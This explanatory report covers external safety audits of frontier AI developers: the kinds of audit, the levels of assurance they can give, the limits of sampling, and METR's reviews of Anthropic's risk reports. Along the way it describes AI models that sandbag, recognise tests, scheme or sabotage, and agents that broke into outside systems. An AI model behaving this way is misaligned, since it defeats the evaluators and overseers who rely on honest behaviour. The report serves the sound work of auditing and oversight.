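# External safety audits of AI developers and the role of staff's own accounts

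## What is an external safety audit, and what are staff framings?

An external safety audit is an examination of an AI developer's safety claims, systems or practices by an outside body with access to at least some non-public information. Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release. More recently, outsiders have also begun to examine the companies themselves, looking at how they decide what to release, who is allowed to object, and what they do about worrying results.

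Suppose an outside team tests an unreleased model's ability to break into computer networks, and the model succeeds at a task that its predecessor failed. The team learns what the model did, but an auditor with access to the company can also ask who saw the result, whether they took it for a real jump in ability or a quirk of the test, and what they decided to do about it. Engineers at two companies might see identical scores and respond differently, with one group holding the release to build a safeguard and the other concluding that the test was no good and shipping the model.

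Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that for many risks, a company's rules, controls and working norms matter as much as the model. One of its examples is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside developers, so it has an interest in the argument. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Frontier AI Auditing* from a comparison with aviation, nuclear power and financial auditing, though two of them work at Apollo. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole organisation.

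### The parts of an audit

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. In Roman times it referred to official examinations of spoken accounts, and auditors began checking written records only later, as Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI*. Mökander defines a modern audit as a structured process in which someone assesses an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with predefined standards, regulations or norms. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems, or of the organisations that run them. Most people use "auditing" more loosely, but Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work that does both with deep access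 to non-public information. In their judgement, nothing had fully met that description by December 2025.

A proper audit needs a claim, a criterion to judge it by, evidence, and a conclusion with a stated degree of confidence. In May, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review that has all four (METR, 2026). METR examined one section of a risk report by Anthropic. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. The claim was that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The criterion was whether the report adequately supported that claim. METR's evidence was the report, further material that Anthropic shared in confidence, and some non-public information from an earlier review.

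Part of Anthropic's case rested on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the wording was flawed. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence. But it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low but held that the report had failed to establish this, a finding that people will miss if they read only an audit's overall conclusion.

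The easiest thing for auditors to leave vague is how confident they are in their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much of a conclusion depends on taking the company's word.

### Four activities that share the name

The most common kind of audit is model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities in a given domain. Typically, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. For example, the claim might be that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and the criterion might be a score on a set of laboratory problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit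 that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, while the standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

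An auditor reviewing a risk report mainly examines an argument, as METR did with Anthropic's report. METR could find the miscounted answer without running the model. The auditor may also use model evaluations, but as evidence for or against a premise.

A compliance review compares what a developer does with what it has promised or what the law requires. These promises are usually set out in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. This kind of audit is well established in older industries. Mökander quotes a definition of safety auditing as a check that a business does what it says it does and what it legally should do. He also reports the common complaint that such audits can become box-ticking,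 which wastes money and falsely reassures everyone. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a developer can keep all its promises even if its framework is weak.

Incident investigations start from something that has already gone wrong and work backwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August and lists it among its risk assessments in *Featured Research*. Investigators often start with no settled claim to check, only a developer's account of events and a set of records that can be too large for people to read. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that the evaluators who looked into the Hugging Face incident relied on other AI agents to search for harmful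 actions, and acknowledged that this brought its own limitations and biases.

One project can mix several of these. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, using whatever evidence is needed to check each one. If the claim is that no model has tried to subvert its overseers during use inside the company, an evaluator needs tests of the model, logs, monitoring records and some idea of what staff do when a monitor raises a flag.

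Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors concentrated on models' capabilities and, increasingly, on their tendencies, such as deception, but paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. This has started to change. NPR reports that in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

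### Who the auditors are

The field is small, and NPR quotes one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The non-profits METR and Transluce, along with Apollo Research, do much of the work that involves access to developers' unreleased models. Governments have their own bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period under an access agreement. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports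 that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, and the stay in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is six weeks.

### Organisational context and the people in it

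An assessor who spends four months inside an AI developer will see its organisational context as well as its models. Organisational context means the roles, incentives, rules, pressures and habits within which people do safety work. Safety culture is a narrower term for the shared assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk. Auditors in other industries take both seriously, because most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or errors in handling rather than from a broken part. Mökander calls assessing and improving safety culture the main objective of a safety audit.

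Staff framing is how a developer's own staff understand and explain that context. An auditor can check plain testimony, such as "The test finished on Tuesday," against a timestamp, but no timestamp can directly confirm a framing such as "We treat that test as a formality." Two researchers may agree on every date in a launch schedule, while one sees the deadline as what keeps cutting into testing time and the other sees it as the only thing that makes testers stop polishing and report their results.

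Anthropologists distinguish such accounts from an observer's. An *emic*, or insider, description uses the categories of the people described, while an *etic*, or outsider, description uses the observer's. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetician can detect that the *p* in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" does not, but English speakers treat both as the same sound.

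In a hypothetical release log, the words "release exception" appear four times in one quarter. The auditor reads the safety framework, finds that it requires complete tests before launch, and records four departures from policy. This is an outsider description, and it may be entirely correct. The team that granted the exceptions calls them "carry-overs". Its members say that each model was a small update of one they had already tested, that the old results still held, and that the form had no other box for this. Suppose the team instead calls them "Friday passes", because they go through when a launch is due on Monday and nobody wants to be the person who stops it. The log and the count of four departures would be the same, but an auditor should expect the team to act very differently when a dangerous model comes along.

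The insiders' version is not necessarily the true one. "Carry-over" may be a euphemism for skipping a test. An auditor who hears the term can check whether the old results covered the new models. This is an example of triangulation, which means checking one kind of evidence, such as an interview, against others, such as records or tests. Outsiders also have their own blind spots and purposes. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described an internal culture that, as ITPro reported, "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That description uses a plaintiff's categories, and even if it is accurate, OpenAI's engineers may not recognise their daily work in it.

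### Where staff framings might matter

An auditor has practical reasons to ask which conclusions about a developer's safety practice require staff framings, since framings are harder to obtain and publish than test scores. Interviews take time, employees may be guarded, and developers control much of what an auditor can repeat. For example, under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true, which Apollo may then cite. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, the removal of confidential material before publication.

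An auditor needs only two dates to establish that a test ran before a release, but somebody probably has to talk to the people who ran it to establish that they would have felt free to stop the release. Many of the conclusions that outsiders care about fall between these two cases. For example, records are often enough to show whether a developer followed its own framework. But if the framework calls for extra safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, someone at the company had to decide what counted as significant, and the records may contain only the answer "no", without the reasoning behind it.

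## What can an outside audit establish about safety practice?

How much an audit can establish depends on the kind of claim the auditor is checking. Suppose a developer makes five claims about one risk. First, its new model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a pathogen. Second, the developer has built a filter to block such help. Third, the filter stops nearly every dangerous request. Fourth, the developer has always followed the rule in its safety framework that no model this capable ships until a red team (people who attack a system to find its weak points) has tried to get past the filter. Fifth, the people in charge would hold a launch if the red team got past the filter a week before it.

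The claims get harder to check in roughly that order. An auditor might confirm what the model knows about biology in a few days, but could never be fully sure what people will do about a future launch.

### Whether a model has a property

Auditors can often prove that a danger exists, but they can rarely prove that it doesn't. Solving a hard laboratory problem proves that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have produced the answer or the model might have been sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to stay under a threshold). Tests for bad tendencies have the same limit. One clear episode of sabotage disproves the claim that a model never sabotages its users' work, while a thousand clean runs only make the claim more plausible.

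The auditor takes some things on trust, including that customers get the same model it tested, with the same settings, and that the developer has not trained the model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on test questions, and suggest that evaluators plant marker text in their tests so that they can find out later if a developer broke the promise. The hardest thing to check is whether the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

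Developers sometimes acknowledge these limits. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model, Anthropic warns that a low score for a bad behaviour is not a strong guarantee about how the model will behave in real use. The scores came from about 100,000 queries built on some 750 starting instructions, far fewer than the model gets from customers, so the tests were bound to miss some very rare failures. Average scores can also hide how serious the failures are. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Results can depend on the setting too. When Anthropic's automated auditor let the model operate a simulated desktop computer, it got the model to write detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Some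 kinds of misuse in that pilot were absent or much rarer when the model could only exchange text.

Outside evaluators have similar worries. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance ("It's a mess"). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what models can do, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still counts test results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen, despite his doubts about test results, thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing it for some very long-term goal. That is reassuring, but it may not last. NPR also quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warns that models are becoming so aware of their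 situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when they believe nobody is watching.

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. According to the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic, preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and the summary includes a warning not to treat the testing as evidence either way. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists its assessments, dates the entry to 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint arrived.

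The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the same model and did report finding no sabotage of safety research on its tasks. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier Claude models, even though it was better at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% and 62% for the earlier models. The institute added that a model might sabotage work extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of getting away with it. The two bodies ran different tests, which may explain why Apollo saw so many remarks about testing and the institute so few. Both responses seem defensible, because the institute's result supports a narrow claim about its own tasks, and Apollo refused to treat a clean preliminary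 run as anything more than that.

High test awareness cannot be the whole reason for Apollo Research's refusal, since in May it assessed Meta's Muse Spark, the most test-aware model it had seen. Apollo has also become more guarded in its conclusions. In November 2025 it judged that one OpenAI model was likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In July 2026 it said only that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the comparison models, which offers little reassurance if those models are scheming too.

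Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine models during training. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and reasons in ways that evaluators cannot follow, and that versions from the middle of training might be worse at this. Apollo wants outsiders to test those versions, inspect the training data, and review a log of what the developer did each time it saw something worrying. The log matters because a developer that trains away one worrying behavior after another may end up with a model that only appears safe, even if each fix was reasonable. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it hopes to do these assessments itself.

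### Whether a safeguard exists and works

To show that the biology filter exists, the developer can let the auditor read the code and send a dangerous request through the live product. This is about the easiest check in an audit. The claim fails if the filter exists only in a design document, or if the developer switched it on only in the copy of the system it set up for the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues describe a subtler failure that they call "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly report that the flagship model has a filter while an internal version runs without one. An auditor without enough access to list every version has to trust someone at the developer to supply the list.

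The claim that the filter works takes more evidence, because it covers performance over time and under attack. The auditor needs attempts by skilled people to bypass the filter, logs from real use, and some evidence of what happens after an alarm. One bypass that works every time refutes the claim. Parts that work individually can also fail in combination, as when a user collects two harmless-looking halves of a recipe from separate chats. The finding also goes out of date quickly. It may no longer hold if the developer loosens the filter's threshold or gives the model a new tool, even though the model itself is the same. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change.

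Safeguards often include a person, such as someone who decides whether an alarm matters. The log shows when they closed the alarm, but one closed in forty seconds could have been handled by an expert who knew the pattern or by a tired employee clearing a queue. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) includes walkthroughs among a reviewer's sources. In a walkthrough, the reviewer follows one workflow from start to finish and notes who is responsible for each step. This would probably distinguish the two cases, at least for the alarms the reviewer follows.

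### Whether the developer follows its framework

Homewood and colleagues look only at whether a developer complies with its framework, not at whether the framework is strong enough. Even to check compliance, a reviewer first has to turn the developer's promises into something measurable.

The cheapest way to check compliance is to grade each promise as written, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Alternatively, the developer can break a promise into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. Homewood and colleagues do this for the objective of keeping a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Their controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. A more elaborate method is to grade whole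 processes on a five-step maturity scale, but companies seldom use it for compliance and it costs more to set up.

Controls make a breach easier to find, but they can also come apart from their purpose. The quarterly review may have taken place every quarter and lasted ten minutes. How much of this a reviewer notices depends on the sources. Homewood and colleagues sort these into four tiers:

- **Structural** sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, cover how the company means to govern itself.
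- **Procedural** sources, such as approval emails and internal reports, cover how it puts those intentions into effect.
- **Operational** sources, such as staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, cover what happens day to day.
- **Technical** sources, such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests, cover the models and the infrastructure.

A single untested release disproves the claim that the developer kept its rule "every time". Some promises, though, are too vague to break. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may have to report that it cannot determine compliance with such a requirement, which seems better than a meaningless pass. The reviewer also has to trust that the records are complete and were not written up afterwards with the review in mind.

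### What 60 clean release records show

Suppose the developer keeps a log of every release, including small updates and internal versions. The auditor draws 60 entries at random, checks each against the red team's files, and finds no breach of the rule. Let *p* be the true share of releases that breached it. The chance that one random entry is clean is 1 − *p*, so in a long log the chance that all 60 are clean is (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor then asks how large *p* could be before a clean draw would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

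(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, then, the breach rate is below about 5%. In other words, if the true rate were 5% or higher, a random draw of 60 would come up clean less than one time in twenty. This is a useful result but a fairly weak one. A developer that skipped the test for one release in every hundred would pass this check about 55% of the time. An auditor who wanted to bring the bound down to 1% would need 299 clean records. (A short log helps a little. If there were only 200 releases in all, 60 clean ones would leave room for at most eight breaches, or 4%, at the same confidence.)

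All of this depends on the random draw. If the developer chooses the 60 records, the chance of a clean set is no longer (1 − *p*)^60. If it also wants to pass and has at least 60 clean records, the chance is 1. If a log has 400 entries and 100 are breaches, a random draw of 60 would miss every breach less than once in ten million tries, but a developer could easily pick 60 clean entries. A clean set of 60 chosen records out of 400 is compatible with as many as 340 breaches, a rate of 85%. Chosen records can mislead even when nobody is dishonest, because a helpful employee who sends over the best-documented releases has probably picked the most careful ones.

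A random sample can also mislead. If a team skipped the whole process, its release may be missing from the log, and then no sample will include it. The auditor also has to recognise the breaches in the sample. If the checks catch only half the breaches, the bound roughly doubles, to just under 10%. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs along with an account of where the developer's computing power went, since this could reveal a model missing from the records. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

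The same arithmetic applies to model tests. Anthropic did not draw its 100,000 queries at random from real use, but even if it had, a test with no failures would only put the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. A model that answered ten million queries a day could still fail up to 300 times daily.

### Whether people would act well in a case they have not met

An auditor can get only indirect evidence of how a developer would respond if a red team broke through its safeguards a week before a launch, because that launch has not happened. The auditor can look for similar past cases, such as a time when somebody delayed a release over a bad result, and ask what happened to that person afterwards. Exercises help, as does knowing who has the authority to stop a launch and whose bonus depends on the date. The auditor can also ask staff what they expect their managers to do in that situation.

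Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what incentives that person had, can better judge how far to trust it. They also think that if staff interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners in some area, this may point to gaps in the technical safeguards.

Here too, the claim is easier to refute than to support. If a manager overruled a similar objection last spring and the objector then lost her team, that is strong evidence against the claim. An auditor who finds no such case has learnt only that conditions look favourable. The auditor must still trust that what people say in an interview predicts what they do under pressure, that the same people will be in charge, and that a rival's launch in the same week would not change their minds.

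Homewood and colleagues list reasons why employees might hold back in interviews, including fear of retaliation, a belief that speaking up will change nothing, a wish to protect their pay, and confidentiality agreements. An auditor who hears no complaints should therefore not be reassured. But Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems that they had kept from upper management.

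### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can take less on trust by staying longer and seeing more. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time | Access | Staff interviews | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; written statements from the company; organisation chart | Key staff, on governance and reporting lines | In three weeks, no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
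| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records | Safety, security, policy and product staff, on how decisions work in practice | Internal tests gave the same results again, and staff followed the release gate for this launch | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | All relevant staff | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; collusion; compromised hardware |
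| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; computing hardware; physical sites | Staff at short notice | The developer kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for assessing safety practice. At AAL-1, interviews mostly establish how the company is organised, and the auditor takes its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor asks how people make decisions and compares their answers with policy, release checklists and records of who raised which concerns. This can expose sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them.

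Under AAL-4, the auditor drops that assumption and must expect a rich and determined developer to cheat wherever it can. Any alteration to the logs must be detectable. Specialists check the chips for tampering and destroy some of them to do so. Inspectors arrive unannounced. Several independently selected audit teams with no shared dependencies verify the same facts, and other experts test the verification system by attacking it. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power that the developer has not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control, and they expect governments would have to take part.

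They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would also need far more detailed criteria than these. One existing standard for evaluators is AEF-1, which Brundage's own institute helped write and which he calls an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*.

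All four example conclusions concern a model, a test, a release gate or a training run, and none concerns how people would behave in a new situation. An AAL-4 audit could establish that nobody had hidden a training run without establishing whether anybody would have stopped a dangerous one.

### Cheaper reviews and a narrower remit

Few developers would volunteer for unannounced inspections, so less demanding options are worth considering. Homewood and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the AALs, break a compliance review into six choices: who does it, what they read, how they measure compliance, what they publish, what happens after a breach, and when the review happens. They suggest three combinations of these choices.

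In the minimalist package, a large accounting firm reads structural documents at a time the company chooses. The company announces that a review took place, but doesn't have to delay any actions if there is a breach. Such a review could establish little more than that the right documents exist. The middle package adds an evaluation firm, procedural records and staff interviews, and runs every twelve months. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive package uses all four tiers of sources and ends with a public summary. Homewood and colleagues favour mixed teams because one firm rarely has all the skills needed. The big accounting firms know compliance work but have little background in frontier AI, whereas in 2025 evaluators such as METR and Apollo had plenty of AI expertise but no experience of compliance reviews.

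Developers have fair reasons to hesitate over outside audits. Staff lose time to interviews, lawyers have to check what information is released, and every outsider with access could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but that count covers third parties of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how risky reviewers are. A review can also reach the wrong conclusion. An audit firm that hopes to keep a large client may be too lenient, and a finding of non-compliance can damage a company that did nothing wrong.

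The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a narrower role for outside assessors, based on practices among the industry body's member companies. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, use different methods to check its conclusions, or contribute expertise that it lacks. The report excludes broader auditing and checks on regulatory compliance. The developer decides when to engage assessors and how deeply, based on what it expects to be most informative, and gives them only the information they need.

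This protects trade secrets, and an assessor may do a tightly defined job well in a short time. But an assessor given only the information needed to answer an agreed question is unlikely to discover a problem that nobody thought to ask about. At the imaginary developer, the Forum's assessor could test the model's abilities in biology, attack the filter, and check whether the developer's tests met its internal requirements, but none of these jobs covers how staff would behave in the week before a launch.

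The broadest of the Frontier Model Forum's methods is a "holistic review", in which an assessor follows the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. This can catch mistakes that no test would reveal, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none. However, the Forum concedes that the documents in such a review describe intended designs and give limited insight into how safeguards perform under stress.

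## What have reviews of developers' own risk reports shown?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's written case for the safety of its models five times and published a good deal about how it did so. These reviews are probably the best-documented examples of an outsider following a developer's reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice in case its safety framework later required such reports. The report concludes that Anthropic's deployed models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

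### How METR reviewed the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed an exchange of about ten weeks with Anthropic. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the passages it planned to redact. The two groups could discuss the draft in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic later let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

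METR received three kinds of non-public evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included sample data from earlier alignment tests, a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for autonomy. Old test records are probably the most trustworthy of this evidence because nobody produced them with METR in mind, although Anthropic still chose which ones to share.

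Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist set out assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability covered by the safety framework. Another was that the model had no known capabilities that depended on tools or settings METR had not received. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, including which assumptions it had confirmed.

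A checklist takes little effort, and it makes it hard for a company to claim later that nobody asked. But several items concern what is "known" about the model, and the person who fills in the form can honestly confirm that there is no known problem when another team at the company knows of one.

To guard against this, METR asked Anthropic to make the answers visible to employees, who might spot a mistake, and to let it interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether they believed the same things. These measures conflict slightly, because employees who have read the answers are no longer suitable for the interviews. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person this way and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a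 single interview is a weak test.

METR then asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- what it had done about a deceptive "persona" that appeared in early versions of the model
- how it had calculated the growth in effective computing power from one model to the next
- how far training might have affected the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it

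Anthropic responded on all five, though METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. The answer on whistleblowing was narrower than the question. Anthropic stated that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks or safeguards. That answer would not cover an employee who found the report misleading but saw no breach of the framework, or one who had complained only to friends. The question was still worth asking, because a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false answer than by staying silent.

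METR picked out sixteen claims and graded each on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It never gave the lowest grade for information or reasoning, which meant a flaw so severe that METR would reject the report's main conclusion. METR agreed with fourteen claims, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted overall that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

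An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its risk report and dealt with other points in conversation or in writing. The exchange very likely improved the report, but readers can't tell from the counts alone how often Anthropic supplied better evidence and how often it just softened a sentence.

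### The answer that turned out to be wrong

One of the checklist answers concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Evaluators read this reasoning for signs of what a model is trying to do, but it is weaker evidence if training has rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR said afterwards that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about its training methods. The correction also affected METR's verdict, which cited the training pressure in one of the three significant issues that remained.

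So a company can give an auditor a wrong written answer without anyone lying. The person who fills in the form may not have worked on the training. They may have asked the wrong colleague, or the right colleague may have misunderstood the question. If METR had simply filed the completed checklist, it would have relied on the mistake and given it the credibility of an outside review.

This episode is weak evidence that auditors must talk to staff. According to METR, a request for more detail was enough to bring the error to light, and Anthropic did the investigating itself. METR doesn't credit an interview with exposing the error, and it doesn't report whether its one structured interview covered the subject. A search of the training records might have worked just as well.

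The right check depends on the kind of miscommunication, which METR's account does not specify. If one team used "negligible" for an amount that another team would have found worrying, an auditor would want to hear how both teams understood the word. If somebody hadn't heard about part of the training, checking a log would have settled it. Either way, one known error is not enough to estimate how many wrong answers an auditor would typically miss.

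Something similar happened the next summer. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests, and it disclosed three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then found a fourth case while assembling material for METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. Having to give evidence to an outsider may lead a company to recheck it, even before the outsider has read anything.

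### Four more reviews in 2026

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again covered sabotage, this time by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that a model might automate research. Anthropic published another risk report in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's case on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

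| Review | Non-public evidence | Main disagreement | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test samples, checklist, written answers, interviews | How much the alignment tests and the model's written reasoning could rule out | Low |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Weak alignment evidence; too little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | Very low but not negligible |
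| May 2026 | Supplement with survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and some monitoring results; material from the March review | The staff survey could not support the conclusion | Very low, but the report had not established it |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The report's methodology | Low |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Whether the models had already crossed an early warning threshold | Low |

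The October 2026 row relies partly on thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

METR's access did not grow steadily over the year. In March and May it mentioned no assurance checklist and no staff interviews of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues had less information than the pilot's reviewers and called their review "relatively lightweight". They explained that their engagement began before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Sixteen days later METR published the November review, which was part of a study with high access to Anthropic. An auditor's access seems to depend heavily on the agreement in force when the work starts.

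METR did become more open about its exchanges with Anthropic. In March and May it published two versions of each review, one of the original report and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see which weaknesses the report had before an outsider pointed them out. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. The March revisions removed two significant and six minor issues, and METR listed each one, whereas in the pilot readers had only the totals.

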